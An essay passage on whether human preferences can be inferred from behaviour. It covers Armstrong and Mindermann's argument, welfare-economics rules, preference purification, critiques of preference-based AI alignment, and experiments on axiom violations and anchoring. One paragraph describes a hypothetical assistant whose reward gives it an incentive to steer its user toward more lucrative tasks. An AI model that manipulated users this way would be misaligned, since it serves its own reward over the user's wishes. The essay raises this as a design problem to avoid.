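Nobody knows whether these rewards are correct. Kim and colleagues compared them with those from the standard method and found correlations of about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking. Two runs of the new method correlated only slightly more strongly with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Modelling foresight therefore improved the predictions without much changing the inferred rewards, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the method recovers people's preferences better. Researchers could test this by paying some participants to arrive quickly and others to avoid any risk of collision, then checking whether the inferred rewards differ accordingly.

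## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Kim and colleagues could predict much of what people did on the road, but they could not check whether the rewards they had inferred were correct. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that more observation does not solve this kind of problem. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation she could face could not deduce what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses.

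### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. Her policy π lists the action she takes in each situation. Her planner p turns R into π, errors included. The three fit together as

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R, which is like trying to work out one of two numbers from their sum.

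Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. A woman who takes flat A may therefore love it, hate it or care only about the colour of its front door, since in each case there is a planner under which she takes A.

Researchers already knew of two milder problems. First, doubling all the rewards or adding 10 to each leaves the best action unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same too. Second, two reward functions can make the same action best in one environment and different actions best in another. An observer can tell them apart by watching someone act optimally in more environments. This does not work when the observer does not know the planner, because the policy π already describes the person's behaviour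 in every environment.

An AI assistant that knows nothing about R cannot make up for this by acting cautiously. Suppose it has to choose one of two flats for the woman, one worth 1 to her and the other −1. She loses 2 if it picks the wrong one, and 1 on average if it tosses a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the largest possible loss.

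### Three simple explanations that nobody believes

A planner that ignores every reward looks contrived. When theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three absurd but simple pairs of planner and reward, which they call degenerate.

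The table applies them to the woman who views flats A, B and C in that order and takes A. It also includes the satisficing explanation and its negation, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back.

| Explanation | Reward for A, B, C | How she chooses | What she is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 9, 7, 6 | takes the first flat worth at least 5 | wants a good flat without too much effort |
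| Indifferent planner | 0, 0, 0 | follows π whatever the rewards | wants nothing |
| Greedy planner | 1, 0, 0 | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | wants only to do what she in fact does |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1, 0, 0 | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | always does what she most dislikes |
| Negated satisficing | −9, −7, −6 | takes the first flat worth at most −5 | likes C best and settles for a flat that is bad enough |

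All five explanations can also fit her behaviour in other situations. If she takes C when the agent shows it first, the greedy planner's reward function assigns a reward of 1 to taking C in that situation.

All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, whichever pair that is. Suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair is a million bits long. A programmer can add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward, which produces π. He can then add instructions that turn π into a planner that ignores its input, and set all the rewards to zero. If these additions take 100 bits, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. Similar additions produce the other two degenerate pairs.

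The negated pair is also about as simple as the original, since a programmer only has to reverse some signs. In the flat example, "at least 5" and "at most −5" take about the same amount of code. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether the woman likes flat A best or least.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the satisficing pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the additional instructions are short.

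Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy, so an observer who counts running time as well as length has no reason to reject it. If he requires only a simple reward function, the indifferent pair still qualifies because its reward is the simplest possible, and if he requires only a simple planner, the greedy planner qualifies. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could then treat the woman as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

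### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. They only conjecture that the sensible pair, the one most people would accept as a fair account of what she wants and where she goes wrong, is more complex. Their case against Occam's razor partly depends on this conjecture.

The difference matters because a common form of Occam's razor halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. If the indifferent pair is 100 bits longer than the sensible pair, the odds are about 10^30 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair, and if it is 100 bits shorter, the odds are reversed. Both pairs fit everything the woman could do, so watching her for longer would not change the odds.

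One of their three arguments for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. A complete account of someone's planner would have to include the size of the anchoring effect for each product and explain, for example, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that judgments about rationality depend on who makes them. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. A sensible account of a person's preferences and decision-making would therefore need information about the judge's outlook, which the person's behaviour does not contain. The paper adds that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple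 way to infer preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

### Would the argument also defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that similar reasoning would imply that physicists cannot discover the laws of nature. A physical theory applies laws L to initial conditions C to produce the whole history of events E, so L(C) = E has the same form as p(R) = π. It also has degenerate solutions. In one, the universe begins as an empty void and the laws list everything that happens afterwards. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. Physicists reject such theories, partly because they want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. If the laws merely listed events, for example, posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have made no difference.

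Kokotajlo also thinks the three arguments for the conjecture miss the point. Human behaviour is complicated, so the sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because a programmer would have to build them from the sensible one. He claims only that Armstrong and Mindermann have not ruled this out.

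Armstrong answered that predicting events in physics corresponds to predicting π, and that splitting π into p and R is a separate step. He also argued that the sensible pair contains more than π. An observer could use it to list how far the woman falls short of her best option in every situation, and that list would be long and irregular. With the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy planners and always one for the anti-greedy planner. A program for the sensible pair has to contain both her behaviour and the irregular list, so Armstrong expects it to be longer.

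Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for her behaviour already applies a sensible planner to a sensible reward, the list requires almost no extra code. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, because nobody has found a simple way to calculate the list from behaviour.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains open. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can settle the matter by finding the shortest program for human behaviour. The sensible pair could be the shortest if brains store something like a reward separately from the processes that pursue it, but if wants and habits are thoroughly mixed, the shortest program may not contain such a pair at all.

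Armstrong has the stronger case about the negated pair, which would be a problem even if the sensible pair were the simplest. Two negations that cancel out would be harmless in physics. If physicists swapped the labels of positive and negative charges, the forces between charges would stay the same, because they depend on the product of the two charges. But an assistant that tries to improve on the woman's own choices keeps R and discards p. If R has the wrong sign, nothing is left to cancel it, and the assistant will look for the flat she would like least.

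Experiments do not remove this ambiguity. An observer could offer the woman £500 to take flat C and conclude from her acceptance that she wants money. But her response to the offer is already part of π, so it also fits the view that she dislikes money and always acts against her own wishes.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People judge what others want every day, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

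The Boltzmann model contains such an assumption, since it requires β to be zero or more. If β could be −1, a woman whose utilities for the flats are −9, −7 and −6 would choose exactly as a woman with utilities of 9, 7 and 6 does when β = 1. An observer who rules out negative values assumes that people tend to choose what they value. This is sensible, but he did not learn it from their choices. The algorithms that infer temptation or forgetfulness also depend on assumptions about which biases people have, or on knowing what people want in some tasks.

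It is unclear how many assumptions an observer needs. Armstrong thinks two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but many similar pairs would remain. Someone who tried to exclude them all would end up specifying the sensible pair by hand. Armstrong is still fairly optimistic, because people make similar assumptions about one another and programmers can use their own.

His example of how that could go wrong is clickbait, which is roughly what people click on but do not really want to see. Click data does not show what readers want, so the employees who label examples for a filter have to judge this themselves. If their assumptions differ from the readers', the filter will remove articles that some readers value.

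Advertising raises the same difficulty. Suppose a woman buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. An AI system could conclude that she wants the product, or that the advertisement made her act against what she wants. Both explanations fit her purchase, but the system would count the advertisement as helpful under the first and harmful under the second.

An observer who can see how someone reaches a decision may need fewer assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the hand. Two rewards could explain her choice, and in this hand they are exact opposites. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have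 concluded from his confidence that she will lose.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below 50%. The observer could tell the two apart, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that chance. A neuroscientist studying a human Alice would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

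An observer could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. If she stays in with a winning hand and folds a losing one, most people would say she wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this judgment already uses normative assumptions, because Alice would play the same way if she wanted to lose but always acted against her wishes.

### What a learner's choices reveal

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* how much an observer's conclusions depend on what he assumes. They study people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. She learns how much she enjoys each one, but the observer sees only what she watches.

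One possible assumption is that her average regret vanishes over time. Her regret after T evenings is the reward she would have had from watching the best genre every time, minus the reward she actually had:

regret = T·R(best) − Σ R(watched)

If regret divided by T approaches zero, she is learning to choose well. The assumption does not specify how she learns or which mistakes she makes on the way.

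Suppose thrillers are worth 9 to a viewer, comedies 7 and westerns 6. She watches ten comedies and ten westerns, then only thrillers. Her total regret stops at 10 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 50, so after 1,000 evenings it averages 0.05 an evening. If comedies were worth 6 and westerns 7, the same viewing would produce the same regret. An observer can conclude that she likes thrillers best but cannot tell whether she prefers comedies or westerns.

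Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result with an even simpler case. Someone who always takes the same action has no regret, whether that action is better than all the others or all the actions are equally good. So for any method of inferring rewards, there is a learner for whom the observer's average error never approaches zero.

He can still learn to choose well on her behalf by copying whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total regret will exceed hers by at most 1, because he makes the same choices one step later.

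A stronger assumption lets him learn more. Suppose that she follows the Boltzmann model, using her current estimate of each reward, and that her estimates approach the true rewards. Once she has learned enough, the shares of her choices reveal the differences between rewards:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β)·ln(share of a / share of b)

If β is 1 and she watches 844 thrillers, 114 comedies and 42 westerns, then ln(844/114) is about 2 and ln(844/42) is about 3, which are the correct gaps between 9 and 7 and between 9 and 6. Her early choices are less reliable because her estimates were still poor, but they matter less as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method's average error shrinks towards zero.

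The observer has to know β. If β were 2, the same choices would imply gaps of 1 and 1.5. The Boltzmann learner reveals more than the other learner only because she keeps making mistakes and the observer assumes she makes small ones more often than large ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model is not a realistic model of bounded rationality, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know exactly how much every option is worth.

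### Keeping only the rankings that choices never contradict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in 2009. Under it, a policymaker ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and leaves the two unranked if she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y. The policymaker then needs no model of how she decides.

The rankings cannot form a cycle. Suppose the rule ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. If she had to choose one of the three, she could not, because each would be ranked below another available option. The policymaker can therefore always find at least one option in a finite set that is not ranked below any other.

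The method's drawback is that it gives an incomplete order. Suppose the woman who rents the first flat worth at least 5 to her values flats A, B and C at 9, 7 and 6, and a fourth flat, D, at 3. If the agent varies the viewing order, she will sometimes choose A over C and sometimes C over A, so the rule leaves A, B and C unranked even though she values them differently. But she never chooses D when one of the others is available, so the rule ranks all three above D. For a satisficer who sees the flats in every order, the method correctly identifies which flats meet her standard but shows nothing more about her preferences.

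The method works less well for people who make random mistakes. If a woman chooses between flats worth 9 and 6 according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she will take the worse one about 4.7% of the time. Over 50 such choices, she has a 91% chance of taking it at least once, and one mistake is enough to remove the ranking. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can use her mistakes to measure her preferences, but a policymaker who strictly follows Bernheim and Rangel's rule loses information with each new kind of mistake.

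A mistake she makes every time is also a problem. If the agent always shows her A first, she will never choose C over A, and the policymaker will conclude that she prefers A. Bernheim and Rangel allow him to exclude choices made under suspect conditions, for example when a person has misunderstood her options. Excluding choices can also fill gaps in the ranking. Suppose an employee stays in a pension plan when her employer enrols her automatically, but does not join when she has to apply. If the policymaker excludes her failure to apply because he blames procrastination, he will conclude that she prefers to be in the plan. If he instead excludes her decision to stay in because he blames inertia, he will conclude that she prefers to be out of it.

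*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that welfare economists bring in outside values when they decide which choices to exclude. The rule itself also contains a normative assumption, that a policymaker should respect choices a person never contradicts. If someone consistently chose what she most disliked, the rule would rank her preferences in reverse.

### The inner rational agent

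In Armstrong and Mindermann's formula, everyone has a reward function, even if no observer can find it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question a similar assumption in behavioural economics. Many economists treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices.

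Suppose a customer in a canteen takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front. An economist who wants to purify the customer's preferences asks what she would take if she made no errors. But the customer may know everything relevant about both foods and have reasoned correctly, and whichever she sees first may appeal to her more. In that case, better reasoning would not give her a preference that is independent of where the food is, and the economist has no reason to think that she has one.

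This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that an observer cannot identify the right pair of planner and reward from behaviour alone. If the critics are right about the customer, there is no right pair to identify. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and says it applies to the common core of many recent attempts to measure the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent.

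The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubted critics' claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that economists have little evidence about them. He also questioned the critics' view that policies should help people to choose instead of trying to satisfy those preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues clarified what they meant by behavioural welfare economics and acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse it.

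*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one she would hold if her attitudes were coherent, whether or not any part of her mind already holds it. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but there may be several ways to make her attitudes coherent. The customer would be just as consistent if she always took cake as if she always took fruit.

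The critique is weaker when a choice depends on a false belief. Suppose a woman takes flat A because she thinks someone has already rented C. If she would switch to C if she learned it was available, and would call her first choice a mistake, an economist can say that she preferred C without imagining an inner agent. Purification is much harder to defend when the context changes what she wants rather than what she believes.

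Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden also wants economists to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism, which evaluates rules by whether people could agree to them for their mutual benefit. A contractarian canteen manager could offer both cake and fruit without deciding which the customer really prefers, but would still have to choose which to put at the front.

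### Preferences as the target of AI alignment

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise related doubts about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They call the dominant approach preferentist and describe it as a cluster of four claims:

- People approximately maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
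- Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no preference until they have to choose. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates her options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

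The second stage can fail. They give the example of a person who has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding £10 to either option would decide her choice, but it probably would not. She still has to live somewhere, so she may choose one option without ranking it above the other.

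Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. An observer could assume that people make good use of limited time and computing power, instead of looking for the simplest explanation of what they do. This would rule out the explanation that a woman is carefully seeking out the flat she likes least, but not the greedy pair, because someone who wants only to do exactly what she does wastes no effort in doing it. The observer would still need an assumption about what people are likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which evolution shaped people's biases to make the best use of their brains, but they objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

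The critique also concerns what an AI system should do once it has a model of someone's preferences. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 9 for each email it summarises well and 5 for each journey it plans. If it tries to maximise its total reward over time, it has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing assistants that do their best at whatever task the user sets but have no preference between different series of tasks. They concede that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale, and that other solutions may work, such as keeping the system uncertain about which utility function it should maximise.

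"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social roles, rather than match preferences, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. It accepts that learning a reward function is reasonable for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

Preferentists can reply that role standards do not remove the need to infer preferences. A good letting agent has to find out which flat a client wants, and so does an AI system doing the same job. Preferentists can also argue that a utility function can be useful without describing someone perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that the compactness of utility functions is an advantage, and think practical alternatives should be compact too. Their proposal matters most when a client's preferences conflict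 or change over time, because the standards for a good assistant may then require helping the client think instead of choosing for her.

Edelman and colleagues argue that developers need "thick models of value", which represent why people want things and distinguish lasting values from impulses, addictions and social pressure. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. In one of their examples, a person puts her career before her relationships. She may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to pressure from others, and her choices look the same in either case. To tell which, a developer would need other evidence, such as her own account of her reasons.

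## When a choice breaks the axioms of rationality, is it a mistake?

Anyone who corrects for errors in people's choices has to decide which choices are errors. One approach is to show people that their choices conflict and see whether they want to change them. Researchers have done this mostly with the axioms of expected utility theory, the conditions a person's choices must meet if she maximises expected utility.

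Leonard Savage did it to himself. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him over lunch to choose between two gambles, and then between two others. Savage later described them as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
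| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utility function fits both choices. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they cancel out. Both choices then depend on which of these is larger:

0.11·u($500,000) or 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.01·u($0)

Someone who picks gamble 1 must think the first is larger, and someone who picks gamble 4 must think the second is. Savage had broken the independence axiom, under which a person ignores whatever two options have in common. (His own version of it is the sure-thing principle.)

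After comparing the gambles ticket by ticket, Savage switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, find his reasoning coherent but deny that it supports economists who want to correct other people's choices. A broken axiom shows that two choices conflict, but not which one to change. Savage would have been just as consistent if he had kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. To say which choice was the mistake, an observer needs to know how the person made each one.

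The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test that lets the person who made a choice judge whether it was a mistake. He wrote in 2010 that behaviour is rational for a person if she does not want to change it after someone has shown her an analysis of it.

### Arguing with people who break the axiom

Kenneth MacCrimmon had tried something similar in 1968 with 38 business people. After he showed them arguments for and against their choices and interviewed them, they moved towards the axioms. But they may have taken his explanations as a hint about the right answer.

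In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used a second round of choices instead of an interview. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's gambles, with imaginary prizes. Those who had respected independence then read an argument for breaking it, and the rest read an argument for respecting it. When everyone chose again, 17 of the 29 made the pair of choices that Savage had come to regard as an error. With so few people, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, but Savage's argument had clearly not persuaded everyone.

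In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, yet most of their choices were consistent with independence. People may therefore act against the principle they endorse, whether that is independence or Allais's alternative.

A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück used the first design with 147 people and real money.

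| Choices before the argument | Argument they read | People | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected independence | for breaking it | 87 | 33 (38%) |
| Broke independence | for respecting it | 60 | 32 (53%) |

The two movements almost cancelled out, so 87 people respected the axiom before the arguments and 86 afterwards. But the violations were at first split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which in Savage's table would mean choosing gambles 2 and 3. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern.

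The reverse pattern has no well-known argument in its favour, and most of those who gave it up switched to choices that satisfy independence, so their first choices look like slips. Allais's pattern does have an argument in its favour, that certainty is worth something in itself, and 17 people kept to the pattern even after reading the case against it. Violations of the same axiom can therefore be either slips or choices that people are prepared to defend. By Gilboa's test, at least, some of the 60 original violations were not mistakes.

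### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the axioms before showing them any gambles. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students.

In the first stage, participants saw six axioms, drawn as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each one, they decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves. The transitivity rule, for example, would pick A over C for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. Any decision could determine a participant's earnings, so it was risky to pick a rule she disagreed with. Participants also saw a "control" version of each axiom that reversed its conclusion, so someone who preferred A to B and B to C would get C instead of A.

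Between 82% and 90% of participants chose each axiom, compared with 5% to 15% for each control. In the second stage, they made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. Wanting to follow an axiom did not make participants more likely to follow it. Those who had chosen an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

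In the last stage, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had chosen and her own lottery choices. She could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither. The table shows what participants did.

| Rule (number of conflicts) | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory (468) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
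| Six controls, laboratory (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence control, laboratory (29) | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Independence control, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

When people resolved a conflict with an axiom, they changed their choices about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these changes as corrections of mistakes. In the last stage, a participant has strictly more information than before, since she sees the axiom, her choices and the conflict between them together. The advice is also partly her own, because she picked the axiom before she knew what it would require.

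### Correction or deference?

A participant may also change her choices because she thinks the experimenter expects it. When she sees on the screen that her choices conflict with a rule, she may think she has failed a test. The controls were included to measure this effect, and the screen used the same wording for conflicts with them. Across all six axioms in the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit an axiom 47% of the time and to fit a control only 20% of the time. This 27-point gap is fairly good evidence that most people were not simply obeying. Participants who had chosen both an axiom and its control also changed their choices more often for the axioms (40%) than for the controls (19%).

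The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom Savage and Allais disagreed about. In the laboratory the gap was 10 points, with only 29 conflicts in the control group. Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence alone on 500 people online, and the gap disappeared. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the online participants paid less attention and answered more erratically. That would explain the result without any deference to the axioms, because careless answers can look like corrections. Two choices, each between two lotteries, can be made in four ways, two of which satisfy independence, so someone who had broken the axiom and then tossed a coin for each choice would satisfy it half the time. To rule this out, researchers would also have to invite people whose choices already fitted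 the axiom to choose again. Nielsen and Rehbeck decided against this because they expected participants to tire.

Participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. If breaking independence were simply a mistake, we might expect the more reflective group to side with the axiom more often than the other group.

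People who refuse to change their choices are not necessarily expressing a preference either. Dominance is the axiom that a person should take the lottery with the better chance of exceeding every prize level. Hardly anyone can have a reason to break it, and 90% of participants chose it as a rule. Yet 85% of those people broke it at least once in four questions, and they left alone 49% of the conflicts they were shown. They had probably not understood the explanation, or did not think another decision was worth the effort. Participants did tend to leave more conflicts alone towards the end, and in a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, the share left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

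The people who kept breaking independence after reading Savage's argument may have been in the same position, so their persistence is weak evidence of a considered preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave nobody an argument for breaking independence, whereas in Osnabrück such an argument swayed more than a third of the people who had respected independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results support treating some violations as mistakes, but they do not give a policymaker good reason to assume that people who break independence would rather respect it.

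### The same patterns without any risk

A choice can also go wrong because a person misjudges what an option is worth. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether such misjudgments could produce the patterns that prospect theory describes, such as overweighting small probabilities. He described each option as 100 boxes of money. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, she received the average of all 100 boxes for certain. If ten boxes held $25 and the rest were empty, the lottery gave a 10% chance of $25, and the mirror paid $2.50.

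Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that a person would value a 10% chance of $25 at about $3.70 and a 90% chance at about $17, although the average payoffs are $2.50 and $22.50. These prices could reflect her attitude to risk. But if she also values the first lottery's mirror, which pays $2.50 for certain, at $3.70, no attitude to risk can explain that price, because the mirror carries no risk.

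Oprea found that people misvalued the mirrors in the same way as the lotteries, and often to the same degree. They showed apparent loss aversion even in tasks where they could not lose anything. People who showed a pattern most strongly with mirrors also tended to show it most strongly with lotteries. If he is right, economists who estimate people's risk preferences from their choices between lotteries are partly measuring how hard people find it to value the lotteries.

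Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea later reported a similar result for impatience. They offered people money that shrank in several steps, as if discounted for delay, but was paid immediately. People's choices still showed the patterns that economists usually attribute to present bias.

Banki and colleagues (2025), in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed the results on a confusing design. They found that 75% of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants broke dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. In a revised version of the comment, they report that participants who probably did understand the task valued the mirrors at their average and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

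Random errors can produce the disputed patterns because prices have a minimum and a maximum. Suppose four people in five value the mirrors correctly, and the fifth gives a random number between $0 and $25. The average price is then $4.50 for the $2.50 mirror and $20.50 for the $22.50 mirror. The group seems to overvalue small shares and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it has that tendency. If the same people answer randomly about the lotteries, the errors in the two tasks will also be correlated.

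In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea replied that some of these criticisms refute claims he had not made. He had argued that complexity influences how people value lotteries, and had not rejected prospect theory. He points out that the theory has always described behaviour, with some ambivalence about what exactly it describes. This answers the charge that he wanted to discard the theory, but its parameters would mean something different if they measured difficulty instead of taste.

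Excluding everyone who failed the questions does not show whether difficulty causes the patterns. If it does, the people who find the task hardest should both fail the questions and show the patterns, so the exclusions would remove the people the theory is about. But someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will price it like a lottery, and her answer is then not evidence about complexity. The participants who understood are therefore the most informative. They priced the mirrors correctly and still departed from the average with lotteries, so risk itself seems to matter, at least for them. A better test would use mirrors that nearly everyone understands but that still take some effort to value.

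### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Calling a choice a slip or a misvaluation assumes that the person has a preference which the choice fails to reflect. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) doubt that people always have one. They asked students whether they would buy each of several items at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Those digits are effectively random, yet students whose digits were in the top fifth offered more than three times as much as those in the bottom fifth for both a bottle of Côtes du Rhône and a keyboard.

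The bids were still orderly. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. People know which of two things is better, but they make up what they would pay for the first one and then price the others relative to it.

This could explain why demand curves slope downwards even if nobody has a fixed value for anything. A shopper who got used to paying £10 for a bottle of wine will buy less when the price rises to £15, and her friend who got used to paying £20 will buy more at £15. Both respond sensibly to the change, but the price each was used to was an accident. An observer could learn from their purchases which wine they prefer, but not how much either wine is worth to them.

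The students may have thought that the number hinted at the market price. Ariely and colleagues therefore tested something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Participants heard a sample, said whether they would listen again for a small sum, and then named the lowest payment they would accept. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They all demanded more for longer noises. Resource rationality can explain why people stop adjusting early from an anchor, but only if they have a value to adjust towards.

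In a later paper about Tom Sawyer, who got his friends to pay for the chance to paint a fence, Ariely and colleagues argue that people sometimes do not know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one study, they asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. Then they announced that the reading was free. About 35% of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8% of the second.

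Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect on prices. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) found anchoring among Swedish students, though it was weaker among those with higher cognitive ability. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very little with common goods and lotteries. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) made it obvious to participants that the anchor was random. In their large sample, the anchor had no detectable effect on the price people wanted for a bottle of wine, which suggests that some of the original effect came from people treating the number as information.

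Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. They used it to show how little a single surprising result proves. If one surprising hypothesis in ten is true, and an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a first positive result raises the probability that the effect is real to

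(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

One failed replication of the same quality then lowers it to 27%. The replications make it unlikely that a random number can routinely triple what people will pay. People may still have only a rough idea of a thing's value and settle on an exact figure when someone asks.

### Telling the explanations apart

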